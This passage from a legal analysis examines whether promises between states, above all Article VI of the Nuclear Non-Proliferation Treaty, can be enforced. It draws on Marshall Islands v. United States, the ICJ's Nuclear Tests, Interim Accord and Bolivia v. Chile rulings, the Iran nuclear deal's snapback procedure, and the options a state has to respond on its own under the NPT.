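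The exchange is weak evidence about Article VI because Tower was asking about Article I's ban on transferring weapons, one of the firmest provisions in the treaty. If Fulbright's answer shows that Article VI is not self-executing, it shows the same of Article I, however precisely the drafters wrote it. McKeown herself noted that his dismissive view was legally wrong, because a treaty remains the law of the land even if no court can enforce it. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion to Dismiss* (2014), the government had conceded that judicial enforcement of Article VI "was not a central feature of the ratification debate".

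The NPT's 2010 review conference provides better evidence. The parties, including the non-nuclear states, agreed that concerns about compliance should be "pursued by diplomatic means", and that statement covers every obligation in the treaty.

### Binding abroad and unenforceable at home

The United States acknowledged that the NPT "is a legally binding instrument under international law" and that a breach "may give rise to international legal remedies". It did not claim that Article VI was only a political aspiration. According to Courthouse News, the government's lawyer, Sushma Soni, said at the hearing that states with a treaty dispute should use those remedies rather than sue each other in domestic courts. Since the United States also refuses the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction, other states have only diplomacy and whatever measures they may lawfully take in response to a breach.

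The concession still helps them because it makes it difficult for Washington to argue elsewhere that Article VI creates no legal duty. It is also hard to reconcile with McKeown's remark that the parties "could agree only that they hoped to usher in a nuclear-free future".

Ashton objected that the judges said they had no authority to decide what Article VI requires and then decided it. In an email quoted in Courthouse News' *Bid to Force US Out of Nuclear Arms Race Dies*, she wrote that if the nuclear powers offered only hope, the other states gave up nuclear weapons for nothing. Her first point is right, because a court can find a promise unsuitable for judges to enforce without deciding what it requires, and McKeown could have reached the same result without doing so. Her second point overlooks what non-nuclear states gained from one another's restraint.

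### Why the court could offer no redress

The second ground takes up less than two pages of the opinion. McKeown assumed that the Marshall Islands had been injured, but held that federal courts could not remedy the injury because they cannot enforce Article VI.

This step relied on no further treaty language. White had relied on the absence of the other parties, but McKeown relied on her own finding on self-execution, so her second ground fails if the first does. Her reasoning also leaves open whether a single state could sue over a self-executing promise made to many states.

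### The political question

McKeown based her third ground on *Baker v. Carr*, a 1962 case in which the Supreme Court listed six signs of a political question. Any one is enough, and she relied mainly on two. The first is that the Constitution commits the matter to another branch of government. She applied it to the words "pursue negotiations" because the President decides when, where and whether to negotiate with foreign states. She wrote that enforcing those words would make judges a "nanny to the executive".

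The other sign is a lack of standards that judges can discover and apply. The Marshall Islands replied that American courts judge good faith all the time, for instance in labour negotiations. Its complaint quoted a standard summary of contract law that lists evading the spirit of a bargain, "slacking off" and hindering the other side's performance as forms of bad faith. McKeown would not consider good faith on its own, because a judge would also have to decide which measures are "effective", what counts as "cessation" of the arms race, when "an early date" has passed and what it means to "pursue" such complicated talks.

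That is a good answer to the claim in the complaint, but Ashton had narrowed the claim by the time of the hearing in March 2017. She told the judges that an order to attend disarmament talks at the United Nations would be enough, and that the court would not need to tell American diplomats what to say or how to vote. She said the United States had never attended.

A judge can check whether the United States attended negotiations without knowing which measures are effective. But Article VI does not specify a forum, and Washington could reply that it prefers to negotiate with Moscow directly. McKeown did not discuss the narrower request for attendance. The treaty's vagueness is a weaker reason for refusing that request, so a court that refused it would have to rely mainly on the President's control of negotiations.

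### Asking only for a declaration

Davis (2016), in *Promise Despite Overreach in Marshall Islands v. United States*, expected the Marshall Islands to lose but thought its strategy had promise. In her view, its mistake was asking for an order. A treaty party with a concrete injury might do better asking only for a declaration of what the treaty requires and whether the United States has complied. The judge would not have to supervise diplomacy, and interpreting legal texts is ordinary judicial work. The Marshall Islands raised this possibility as a separate question in its appeal.

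The U.S. Department of Justice had already argued against even a bare declaration. It said a finding of breach would contradict the State Department, which had reported in 2013 that the United States was complying with all its arms control obligations. That reasoning would prevent courts from finding that a government has broken any law it claims to obey, which they regularly do. The department's other objection is more serious. The Marshall Islands had said that a ruling would help it "determine its next steps", which sounded like a request for legal advice. Unlike the ICJ, federal courts may not give advisory opinions, because the U.S. Constitution limits them to actual cases.

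McKeown explained in a footnote that the statute allowing declaratory judgments creates no new rights and "presupposes the existence of a judicially remediable right". Article VI gave the Marshall Islands no such right in an American court, so the court had no basis for a declaratory judgment.

The answer is sound if Article VI is not self-executing, but it does not show that every declaration about a treaty would interfere with the President's work. A claimant with a self-executing treaty could still make Davis's argument. The decision also binds only federal courts in the Ninth Circuit, and Davis expected most future suits like this to go to the federal court in Washington, D.C.

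### Problems that drafting can and cannot cure

McKeown's objections overlap, but some come from the wording of Article VI and others from the US Constitution. Drafters of a new treaty can change only the wording.

| Objection | Where it comes from | Could a treaty's authors remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Effective measures" and "an early date" give judges no standard | Wording | Yes, by naming the measures and dates |
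| The promise concerns future steps | Wording | Often, by creating a duty that applies at once |
| The treaty does not mention national courts | Wording | Yes, by providing for lawsuits |
| The President decides when and whether to negotiate | Constitution | No, if the promise is to negotiate |
| Arms control may be too sensitive for judges | Constitution, on one possible reading | No |

The last objection comes from a footnote in which McKeown quotes the legal scholar Carlos Vázquez. Vázquez suggested that American courts might be unable to enforce even a clear agreement to dismantle weapons, because it bears so closely on national security. The court did not have to decide whether he was right. If he is, a treaty requiring the United States to destroy 500 warheads by a certain date would be unenforceable in American courts, however precise its terms.

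American courts may be more willing to enforce promises about other subjects. A duty to deliver medical equipment by a fixed date would not require a judge to supervise negotiations. A duty to pay money would face a different constitutional obstacle, since only Congress can appropriate federal funds. The Senate can also keep a precise promise out of American courts by declaring, when it consents to a treaty, that the provisions are not self-executing, as it did in 1992 with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

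## Promises that the International Court of Justice did judge: France, Greece and Chile

The International Court of Justice has decided what several promises between states require, including promises to negotiate. No court has decided whether a nuclear-weapon state has kept its promise under Article VI, but these rulings give some idea of how a court would rule if it reached the merits.

### How French press statements became binding

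Between 1966 and 1972 France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over French Polynesia, mostly at Mururoa atoll. New Zealand, about 2,500 nautical miles away, complained that the tests dropped radioactive fallout on its territory. France replied that the amounts were negligible.

In May 1973 New Zealand and Australia each sued France, asking the International Court of Justice to declare the tests illegal. France insisted that the Court plainly had no jurisdiction and refused to take part. In June 1973 the Court issued an interim order requiring France to avoid tests that caused fallout on New Zealand, but France carried out two more series of tests. The parallel cases ended in almost identical judgments, *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)* (1974) and *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974).

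During 1974, however, French leaders began to announce that the atmospheric tests would end, in wording that grew firmer over time:

- On 8 June the President's office stated that France would be "in a position" to move its tests underground after that summer's series.
- On 10 June the French embassy in Wellington wrote that the coming atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events".
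- On 25 July President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing told a press conference he had made it clear that this round of atmospheric tests would be the last.
- On 11 October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. Someone pointed out that the embassy's qualifying phrase was missing, and he agreed.

New Zealand's prime minister, Bill Rowling, said on 1 November that France had left itself the option of testing in the atmosphere again. But in December the Court ruled that France had legally bound itself to stop.

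According to the International Court of Justice, a public declaration binds a state if the state intends to be bound. No other state has to accept the declaration, reply to it or give anything in return, and a spoken statement can bind as well as a written one. A judge must infer the intention from the words and the circumstances, and should read a statement narrowly if it limits the state's freedom of action. The speaker must also have authority, as the French president clearly did. The Court treated his statements and those of his ministers as a whole.

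The Court had little direct evidence that France intended to accept a legal obligation, since no French official had said so and France maintained throughout that its tests were lawful. The Court reasoned that France had addressed the whole world and must have expected other states to rely on its words. The same is true of many government announcements, and the Court accepted that not all of them create obligations. But the French statements were unusually specific and concerned the tests at issue in a pending lawsuit.

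### A promise that ended the lawsuit

The Court never decided whether France's nuclear tests were illegal. It reasoned that New Zealand's real aim was to stop them, and that France was now obliged to stop, so there was no longer a dispute. By nine votes to six, it found that the claim "no longer has any object". But New Zealand had asked for a declaration of its rights, which would have been useful against any later tests. The Court also relied on statements France made after the hearings, without reopening the hearings so that New Zealand could comment.

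In the Marshall Islands cases in 2016, the Court would not let statements made during a case create a dispute, but in 1974 it had let such statements end one. The two rulings are logically consistent, since a dispute must exist both when a state files its case and when the Court decides it, but together they favour the respondent. If Britain had publicly promised in 2015 to attend multilateral disarmament talks, it might have disposed of part of the Marshall Islands' claim in the same way, although it would then have been bound to attend.

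Alvarez-Jimenez, in *The International Law Gaze*, calls the 1974 decision "astonishing". *Word Made Law*, a comment published in 1975, argues that the Court chose not to confront the question of illegality and that France might well have ignored a ruling against it. That is plausible, since France had already ignored the interim order. France was more likely to keep a promise it had made itself, and it did stop testing in the atmosphere.

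It is hard to know how much the lawsuits contributed to France's move to underground testing. Ranganathan, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Court*, recalls a Vanuatu delegate telling the World Health Assembly that progress came only after Australia and New Zealand went to court. France said it moved because its weapons programme had advanced far enough for it to test underground.

The Court did allow New Zealand to return if something affected "the basis of this Judgment". It said that France's later withdrawal from the 1928 treaty that New Zealand had used to sue it would not prevent this. In 1995 France prepared to resume underground tests in the Pacific, which it had suspended in 1992. It had promised to exercise "utmost restraint" in testing when the NPT's parties extended that treaty in May, according to The Lawyer's *Nuclear Testing. Timetable of Events*. New Zealand asked the Court on 21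 August to re-examine the situation. The Court dismissed the request a month later because the 1974 judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests.

Ranganathan objects that New Zealand's original complaint was about the harm that testing did to the South Pacific. In 1973 France was testing there in the atmosphere, and scientists learned of the dangers of underground tests only later. The original application partly supports her, since it complained of nuclear tests in the South Pacific that cause fallout, without specifying the type of test. The Court had narrowed the claim to atmospheric tests in 1974, noting that New Zealand's arguments were mainly about those.

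But the French promise could hardly cover underground tests, because France had announced those tests in the same statements. The Court had closed a broad complaint because of a narrower promise, which left New Zealand with only what the promise covered. The pledge of "utmost restraint" would have been even harder to enforce, since a state can claim to be testing with restraint.

### Greece's promise not to object

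In the next dispute, the promise was in a treaty with a compromissory clause. When Yugoslavia broke up, one of its republics became independent as the Republic of Macedonia. Greece, which has a region called Macedonia, opposed the name. The United Nations admitted the country in 1993 under the provisional name "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". It has been called North Macedonia since 2019.

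In 1995 the two countries signed an Interim Accord to govern their relations until they settled the name. Its terms were unequal. North Macedonia had to stop using a symbol on its flag. Greece, which already belonged to the organisations that North Macedonia hoped to join, agreed "not to object" to its applications or membership. Greece could object only if an organisation was going to call the country something other than the provisional name. Either side could take disputes about the Accord to the ICJ, except for the dispute over the name.

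At a NATO summit in Bucharest in April 2008, the members declined to invite North Macedonia to join until the dispute over its name was settled. The Greek prime minister told the Greek public that North Macedonia was not joining "due to Greece's veto". North Macedonia sued Greece that November, and the International Court of Justice decided the case in *Application of the Interim Accord of 13 September 1995* (2011).

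Greece raised some of the objections that Britain later raised against the Marshall Islands. It argued that the decision on admitting North Macedonia belonged to NATO as a whole, so the Court would be judging absent states, and that no judgment could get the country into the alliance. It also argued that a ruling would interfere with the talks over the country's name.

The Court rejected all of these arguments. It had to consider only what Greece had said and done. Both sides agreed that the promise was an obligation of conduct, so it did not matter how far Greece's objection had caused NATO's decision. A declaration would have a practical effect, because North Macedonia's application was still open and Greece would have to respect the ruling in future. The two governments had put a duty to negotiate and a right to sue in the same treaty, so they could hardly have thought that talks ruled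 out a lawsuit.

This reasoning would only partly help a claimant under Article VI. Peter Tomka voted with the majority in 2011, but in 2016 he considered the Marshall Islands' claim against India inadmissible because other nuclear powers were absent from the case. The two positions are consistent because Greece could keep its promise whatever the other members of NATO did, whereas the limits India can reasonably accept on its weapons depend partly on China.

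On the merits, Greece claimed that it had not objected, because NATO does not take formal votes. The Court pointed to Greek letters and speeches, including the foreign minister's warning before the summit that "we will block their accession". Greece then relied on the exception in the Accord, since North Macedonia intended to call itself the Republic of Macedonia inside NATO. The Court held that the exception covered only what an organisation called the country, not what the country called itself. Greece had not objected when North Macedonia joined at least fifteen other organisations on that basis. The Court found Greece in breach by fifteen votes to one, with the judge Greece had chosen for the case dissenting.

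### Withholding one side of a bargain

Greece also argued, in three ways, that North Macedonia had breached its obligations first. It invoked the *exceptio non adimpleti contractus*, a contract law principle that a party need not perform while the other side is failing to. It cited the rule that a state may suspend a treaty after a material breach, meaning the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. And it described its objection as a countermeasure, an otherwise illegal act that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law.

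The Court found that North Macedonia had committed only one breach. One of its army regiments used the prohibited flag symbol in 2004 and stopped that year after Greece complained. The breach was not material, and there was no evidence that it led Greece to oppose North Macedonia's NATO membership four years later. Greece had publicly given a different reason, the unresolved dispute over the country's name.

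The Court therefore did not have to decide whether the *exceptio* is part of international law. This leaves open whether a non-nuclear state could refuse inspections under the NPT because the nuclear powers had not negotiated. The state could not rely on this judgment for a general right to withhold its own performance. It would at least have to prove a breach by the nuclear powers and show that its refusal was a genuine response to that breach.

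### A declaration without an order

North Macedonia also asked the Court to order Greece not to object again. The Court thought a declaration was enough, because it presumes that a state will act in good faith and will not repeat conduct that the Court has declared illegal.

The declaration settled the legal question, but it did not get North Macedonia into NATO. The country joined in 2020, after agreeing with Greece in 2018 to change its name. Greece thus obtained the concession it had wanted in Bucharest, even though it had broken its promise.

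### What good-faith negotiation requires

Greece had also accused North Macedonia of negotiating in bad faith over the name. The Interim Accord did not expressly mention good faith, but the Court held that any duty to negotiate must be carried out in good faith. The treaty kept the name dispute itself out of court, but the Court could still rule on this accusation because it could examine how the two sides had negotiated without saying what they should agree on. In the American case, Judge McKeown refused to consider good faith separately from the subject of the talks.

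The Court assembled its standard from earlier rulings:

- States must enter into talks and pursue them as far as possible, but need not reach an agreement. Under this rule, from the 1931 opinion on Lithuania and Poland, Lithuania did not have to reopen the railway line that Poland wanted.
- Talks must be "meaningful", the rule from the 1969 North Sea Continental Shelf cases, so a state may not simply insist on its own position.
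- A state must not obstruct the talks by breaking off communication, causing unjustified delays or ignoring agreed procedures. A 1957 arbitration between France and Spain over Lake Lanoux is the source for this.
- Each side must pay reasonable regard to the other's interests, as the ICJ held in 1974 in a fisheries dispute between Britain and Iceland.
- The accuser must prove bad faith by clear and convincing evidence, and the failure of the talks is not enough. An arbitration between Chile and Peru established this in 1925.

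By this standard, North Macedonia had not negotiated in bad faith. Sixteen years without an agreement did not prove that either side was at fault. Political leaders in both countries had made inflexible public statements, which the Court said "raise concerns". But in March 2008 North Macedonia had been willing to hold a referendum on "Republic of Macedonia (Skopje)", a name that the UN mediator proposed and Greece rejected. The mediator also thought that both governments were negotiating in earnest.

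A state that attends talks and shows some flexibility can therefore meet the standard fairly easily, even if it bargains hard for years. It is more likely to fail it if it refuses to talk or never considers changing its position.

### A century of Chilean willingness

Greece and North Macedonia clearly had a duty to negotiate, but Bolivia first had to prove that Chile had one. Bolivia lost its coast in a war with Chile between 1879 and 1883, and surrendered most of it in a 1904 treaty (Daily Sabah, 2018). Over the following century, the two countries discussed access to the sea many times. Bolivia eventually asked the Court to declare that Chile had to negotiate an agreement giving Bolivia "fully sovereign access" to the Pacific.

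The International Court of Justice held in *Obligation to Negotiate Access* (2018) that a claimant must prove a duty to negotiate in the same way as any other legal obligation. States negotiate all the time, and doing so does not oblige them to continue. If the claimed duty rests on an agreement, the wording and circumstances must show that the parties intended to be legally bound. Bolivia, the claimant, relied on almost every possible source of obligation.

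| What Bolivia relied on | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Agreements and joint statements between 1920 and 2006 | They showed willingness to talk but no acceptance of a duty, and several did not mention sovereign access |
| Chile's own declarations | They too expressed only willingness |
| Acquiescence, or consent by silence | Bolivia had made no statement that required Chile to respond |
| Estoppel, which stops a state from going back on a statement that another relied on | Bolivia had not shown that it changed its position to its own cost, or to Chile's advantage, because of what Chile said |
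| Legitimate expectations | Arbitrators apply this idea under investment treaties, but it is not a general rule of international law |
| The UN Charter and the Charter of the Organization of American States (OAS) | States must settle disputes peacefully but may choose a method other than negotiation |
| Eleven resolutions of the OAS assembly | They were recommendations, and Chile did not accept a duty by joining the consensus on some of them |

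One of Bolivia's stronger pieces of evidence was an exchange of notes with Chile in June 1950. Bolivia proposed formal negotiations to satisfy its need for sovereign access to the sea. Chile replied that it was willing to enter direct negotiations to find a formula that would make this possible. When states make a treaty by exchanging notes, the second note normally repeats the text of the first and accepts it. Chile's note used different words and took a different position, so the Court found no agreement.

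In 1975 Presidents Hugo Banzer of Bolivia and Augusto Pinochet of Chile signed a declaration at Charaña. They resolved to continue their dialogue and seek solutions to vital issues such as Bolivia's "landlocked situation". The Court accepted that a joint declaration can be a treaty, but this one was worded in political terms and did not mention sovereign access to the sea.

It nevertheless led to serious negotiations. Chile offered a strip of coast north of the city of Arica in exchange for an equal area of Bolivian territory. Under an earlier treaty, Chile had to consult Peru, which proposed that all three countries share sovereignty over part of the area. Chile and Bolivia both refused, and the talks ended. A government can therefore make a detailed offer of territory without having a legal duty to negotiate it.

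Bolivia also relied on the rule about unilateral declarations from the Nuclear Tests cases. Chilean leaders had said over the years that they were willing to help Bolivia acquire an outlet to the sea, and would "give an ear to any Bolivian proposal". The Court quoted its 1974 test and found that these statements did not meet it. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with the French case, since France had not mentioned a legal obligation either. But France had announced a definite decision about its own conduct, which anyone could check, while Chile had mostly described an attitude, which it could change without breaking a specific promise.

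The Court rejected Bolivia's claim by twelve votes to three, as EJIL Blog's *Beyond “Good Neighborliness” in the ICJ 1 October 2018 Judgment* reports. According to the summary on the Court's case page, *Obligation to Negotiate Access to the Pacific Ocean (Bolivia v. Chile)*, none of the legal bases established an obligation to negotiate. The Court added that the two countries could continue their dialogue.

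A claimant under Article VI would not have Bolivia's main problem, because the article is part of a treaty and expressly requires negotiations. In its judgment, the Court said that a duty to negotiate does not generally include a duty to agree, but it gave Article VI as an example of a provision that does require "a precise result". The Court had evidently not abandoned this reading from 1996, although it again gave no reasons for it and neither Chile nor Bolivia had any stake in the point.

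The ruling is less helpful for a claim against a state outside the NPT, such as India. The Court held that a resolution urging two countries to negotiate does not oblige them to, even if they joined the consensus for it. The Court was not discussing customary law, but India could make a similar argument about its votes at the United Nations for disarmament talks, and a claimant would need other evidence that India considered itself legally bound.

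### The standard applied to Britain

No court has applied this standard to Britain's conduct under Article VI, because the Marshall Islands' case ended before the court reached the merits. One can only estimate how a court would have judged the facts alleged in 2014.

Under the ordinary standard, failed negotiations do not prove bad faith, so the Marshall Islands could not have won just by showing that the NPT had been in force for 44 years without producing a disarmament treaty. Its claim that Britain had failed to bring negotiations to a conclusion would therefore have needed the stricter reading of 1996.

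The claim that Britain had refused to negotiate was much stronger, because a state must enter talks before anyone can judge its conduct in them. Britain had voted against multilateral disarmament negotiations and stayed away from the UN working group in 2013. It could answer that it preferred gradual steps in the established forums, and that Article VI does not specify a forum. The Interim Accord did specify one, placing the talks under the UN Secretary-General, so a refusal to attend would have been easier to identify.

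A judge would then have to ask whether Britain's preferred forums offered real negotiations. The main one, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, had not negotiated a treaty since the nuclear test ban of 1996. If Britain insisted on a stalled forum and rejected every alternative, it would begin to look as if it were refusing to negotiate.

Prime Minister David Cameron's rejection of immediate talks on a nuclear weapons convention in 2011 also suggests a fixed position. But the Court considers a government's whole record, and inflexible statements by politicians were not enough to prove bad faith in the Greek case. Britain could point to the arsenal cuts it announced in 2010, which would be evidence that it took disarmament seriously, though reducing an arsenal alone is not the same as negotiating.

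The complaint about Britain's replacement of its nuclear weapons would probably be harder to prove. Greece argued that North Macedonia defeated the purpose of their talks by continuing to use the disputed name and seeking recognition under it, but the Court did not find bad faith. Britain could similarly argue that it was entitled to maintain its arsenal until negotiations succeeded. The cases differ, however, because the Interim Accord allowed North Macedonia to keep using its name, whereas Article VI requires negotiations to end the arms race. A major expansion of the arsenal would therefore be better evidence of bad faith than replacing old equipment.

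On these facts, the Marshall Islands would have had a reasonable chance of showing that Britain broke its duty by refusing to take part in talks, and much less chance on its other claims. It had asked the Court to order Britain to comply within one year. The Greek case suggests that the Court might instead have declared the breach and presumed that Britain would start negotiating.

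## The Iran nuclear deal and the NPT review conferences

Few disputes over nuclear pledges reach a court. A state that thinks others have broken their pledges usually has to suspend its own or complain at a conference. Iran and its opponents have tried suspending theirs since 2018 under the nuclear deal, which had its own enforcement procedure. The NPT offers only its review conferences for complaints about Article VI.

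### A bargain in political form

On 14 July 2015 Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the European Union, Germany and the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme and accept stricter inspections, and the others agreed to lift sanctions. The limits included caps of 300 kilograms on Iran's stock of enriched uranium and 3.67 per cent on enrichment, enough for power reactors but far below the roughly 90 per cent typical of weapons.

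Iran had to perform first. It shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. The United States revoked many of its nuclear-related sanctions only after these steps, on 16 January 2016.

The deal was a political commitment, not a treaty. Nobody signed it, both sides' steps are described in the text as "voluntary measures", and the US State Department told Congress in 2015 that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, argues that whether a commitment is binding depends more on intention than on form, as the International Court of Justice held in the French nuclear tests cases, and notes that the participants "commit to implement" the deal in its preamble. That wording is weak evidence that they meant to be legally bound, given what the State Department told Congress.

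UN Security Council Resolution 2231, which includes the deal as an annex, ended the Council's earlier sanctions on Iran and set out how they could be restored. Those decisions legally bind every UN member, but the American promise to lift US sanctions was not legally binding.

### A veto in reverse

A Joint Commission of all the participants handled complaints under the deal. Sedehi describes the procedure as follows:

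1. The Joint Commission had 15 days to settle the matter.
2. The participants' foreign ministers had another 15 days.
3. The complaining state could then ask an advisory board for a non-binding opinion, due within 15 days.
4. The Joint Commission had five days to consider the opinion.
5. If the complaining state was still dissatisfied, it could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance".

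The notification started the "snapback", which gave the Security Council 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it did not, the old UN sanctions would return automatically.

Normally, a permanent member can protect a friendly government by vetoing sanctions against it. Under Resolution 2231, the Council had to vote to continue sanctions relief, so any permanent member could bring the sanctions back with a veto. Russia and China could not protect Iran from this "reverse veto", as Sedehi calls it.

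Western governments wanted UN sanctions to return automatically if Iran cheated, because Russia or China might otherwise have stopped the Security Council from reimposing measures it had built up over several years. But the deal's enforcement rules heavily favoured the Western side. Iran could in theory have notified the Council of an American breach, but the only result would have been renewed sanctions on Iran. The Joint Commission could also decide disputes over inspectors' access to suspect sites by five votes out of eight, and the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union together held five.

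Iran's main remedy was to stop performing its own commitments, which the deal allowed a participant to do if its complaint remained unresolved.

### Borrowing a treaty to reach the Court

On 8 May 2018 President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The United States began to reimpose sanctions that August, according to the headnotes to a judgment of the International Court of Justice (2021).

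The deal did not let Iran take the matter to court, so Iran relied on the 1955 Treaty of Amity, which covered some of the same conduct. This trade and consular agreement between the United States and the Shah's government had a compromissory clause, which allowed either party to take disputes about the treaty to court. Iran sued under that clause on 16 July 2018, arguing that the new sanctions violated the treaty.

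On 3 October 2018, the International Court of Justice issued a provisional order requiring the United States to stop its new measures from impeding exports of certain goods to Iran, mainly medicines, food and parts needed for civil aircraft safety. On the same day, the United States announced that it was ending the treaty (International Court of Justice annual report, 2024). *Case A-34*, a commentary from the London barristers' group Doughty Street Chambers, says the lawsuit was the reason. The treaty required a year's notice, so it remained in force until October 2019, and its end did not remove the Court's jurisdiction over the pending case.

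The United States objected that the actual subject of Iran's complaint was the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal, which the Court had no power to judge. In February 2021 the Court rejected this objection and all the others. *Alleged Violations of the 1955 Treaty of Amity* (2023), a published report of the ruling, lists among the issues whether the same conduct can breach more than one legal instrument, and the Court accepted that it can. A government therefore cannot keep a treaty claim out of court just because its conduct also broke a political deal.

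But Iran can win only on its claims under the treaty; the Court cannot rule that the United States should have stayed in the nuclear deal. The Court might find that the sanctions violated Iranian trading rights while the treaty was in force, though the United States can still argue that the treaty allowed measures necessary for its essential security. The two sides finished their written arguments in December 2023, and the case was still pending when Doughty Street Chambers published its commentary in 2026.

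A separate case about Iranian assets frozen in the United States suggests what Iran could gain from a victory. In March 2023 the Court found that the United States had violated the 1955 treaty and owed compensation, but declined to order an end to the violations because the treaty was no longer in force. According to Fakti's *UN court sets deadlines for Iran and US to submit submissions* (2026), the two governments failed to agree on an amount within two years. The Court then gave Iran until 25 November 2026 to set out its claim and the United States until 25 August 2027 to reply. Ending the treaty reduced what Iran could gain from winning, though it did not free the United States from either case.

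Iran has since turned to the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which the two countries created in 1981 as part of settling the Tehran hostage crisis. In that settlement, the United States pledged not to intervene in Iran's internal affairs. Doughty Street Chambers reports that Iran is relying on this pledge to challenge military operations the United States has conducted since early 2025.

In an earlier case about the same pledge, the United States called it "a general political commitment" without "language of specific obligation". Judge McKeown raised similar objections to enforcing Article VI in an American court, and they would matter at the Claims Tribunal even though Iran has a forum there. Iran filed the earlier case in 1996 and the tribunal has still not decided it, so a ruling on the new case is probably many years away.

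### Iran cuts back and Europe responds

In May 2019, a year after the American withdrawal, Iran began reducing its compliance in announced steps, which it offered to reverse if it received the promised economic benefits. By July it had exceeded the limits on both its uranium stock and its level of enrichment. In January 2020 it announced that it would no longer observe any limit on the centrifuges it used to enrich uranium, and in April 2021 it began enriching to 60 per cent. These steps gave Iran something to bargain with but did not bring back American sanctions relief.

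Britain, France and Germany argued that Iran could not justify these steps because it had not exhausted the deal's dispute procedure. They started that procedure themselves in 2020, but according to Sedehi, the Joint Commission never met to consider the complaint and the procedure's later stages did not take place.

The United States tried to trigger the snapback in August 2020, but most Security Council members replied that the United States was no longer a participant in the deal. Three European allies that were still participants notified the Council of Iran's non-performance on 28 August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. They had little time left to use the procedure, because Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October.

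On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to continue the relief. FDD's *UN Security Council Nixes Resolution to Halt Reimposition of Sanctions Against Iran* (2025), a brief from an American think tank that favours pressure on Iran, reports that only China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria supported it. The resolution needed nine votes, so it would have failed even without the reverse veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a delay also received only four votes.

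According to the UN Secretariat, the sanctions returned on 27 September. RFE/RL's *Last-Minute Bid By Russia, China To Give Iran 6 More Months Fails* (2025) lists them as an arms embargo, restrictions on ballistic missile activity, a ban on enriching and reprocessing uranium, asset freezes and travel bans.

Iran, Russia and China maintain that the snapback was void and that Resolution 2231 expired in October, which would mean the UN sanctions are gone for good. They make three arguments:

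- The Europeans acted in bad faith. Iran had signed an agreement on inspections with the IAEA on 9 September, and the Europeans went ahead anyway.
- They skipped most of the dispute procedure, which a participant had to complete before notifying the Council.
- They had broken the deal themselves by failing to make the sanctions relief usable, and so lost the right to invoke it.

The procedural argument is the most awkward for the Europeans, because they had used it against Iran. Their best answer is that the relevant paragraph of Resolution 2231 requires only that a participant give notice of what it believes is significant non-performance. Sedehi thinks the paragraph should be read together with the deal, since the deal is annexed to the resolution. Both readings are plausible.

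The third argument resembles the *exceptio* that Greece raised against North Macedonia, on which the ICJ did not rule. Sedehi notes that the Court has also been wary of the related "clean hands" doctrine, which bars wrongdoers from complaining of another's wrong. Sedehi suggests that Iran would do better to rely on reciprocity and good faith.

The permanent members still disagreed in June 2026, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. Russia and China opposed even holding a meeting on the subject, so the Council put it to a vote. Eleven members voted in favor, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained.

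The reverse veto could restore the sanctions without ensuring that they were enforced. The Security Council committee that supervises them decides by consensus, so Russia and China can stop it from adding a company to the sanctions list or examining a violation. They can also block the return of the expert panel that used to investigate breaches. Governments that would rather trade with Iran can cite the legal dispute as a reason to ignore the sanctions.

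The United States can impose sanctions without any other state's agreement. AFP's *US pushes allies, China to back Trump's economic war on Iran* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, warned allies and China to join a campaign to isolate the Iranian economy. A state with that much economic power can punish another for breaking a promise without going to a court or the Security Council, and it can break its own promises with few consequences.

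### Self-help under the NPT

When others break a treaty, a state's main options under international law for responding on its own are to suspend the treaty, take countermeasures or withdraw. Each is harder to use under the NPT than under a treaty between two states.

Suppose Malaysia concluded that the five nuclear-weapon states had broken Article VI, and responded by refusing IAEA inspections. It might first invoke Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which largely reflects customary law. Article 60 contains the rule on suspension after a material breach that Greece invoked against North Macedonia. When two states make a treaty, the victim of such a breach may suspend or end it. When many states are parties, there are three possibilities:

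| Who may act under Article 60 | What they may do | Malaysia's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| All the other parties, unanimously | Suspend or end the treaty, either for the violator alone or for everyone | More than 180 governments would have to agree, including close allies of the accused |
| A party that the breach specially affects | Suspend the treaty between itself and the violator | The failure to negotiate disarmament affects most states in much the same way |
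| Any innocent party, if the breach radically changes every party's position | Suspend the treaty for itself | The five already had nuclear weapons when the treaty began |

Lawyers usually illustrate the last possibility with disarmament. If one party to a ban on a weapon secretly builds it, the others can hardly be safe without that weapon. The failure to negotiate under Article VI is different, because it arguably leaves Malaysia in the position it accepted when it joined. Malaysia would have a better argument if the five nuclear-weapon states rapidly expanded their arsenals.

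Malaysia might instead call its refusal a countermeasure. A countermeasure must be proportionate, stop once the violator complies, and be directed only at the violator. But Malaysia owes all NPT parties, including Indonesia and Vietnam, a duty to accept inspections, so it cannot direct its refusal at Britain alone.

Countermeasures do not have to involve the same treaty. Malaysia could suspend a trade concession it owed to Britain without affecting Indonesia's rights. This would probably do Britain little harm, but a similar measure by the United States could seriously damage Malaysia.

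The Iran nuclear deal was a political promise, and breaking one is not in itself illegal, so the American withdrawal alone did not entitle Iran to take countermeasures. For the same reason, Iran needed no legal excuse to exceed the deal's limits on enrichment. But its safeguards agreement under the NPT remained binding, and Iran did need a legal excuse for anything that violated it.

A state's last option is to withdraw under Article X of the NPT, on three months' notice. It must tell the other parties and the Security Council which extraordinary events led it to leave, but it need not prove that anyone broke the treaty. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. It gave notice in 1993, suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect, and claimed in 2003 that only one more day of notice was needed. It tested a nuclear device in 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions.

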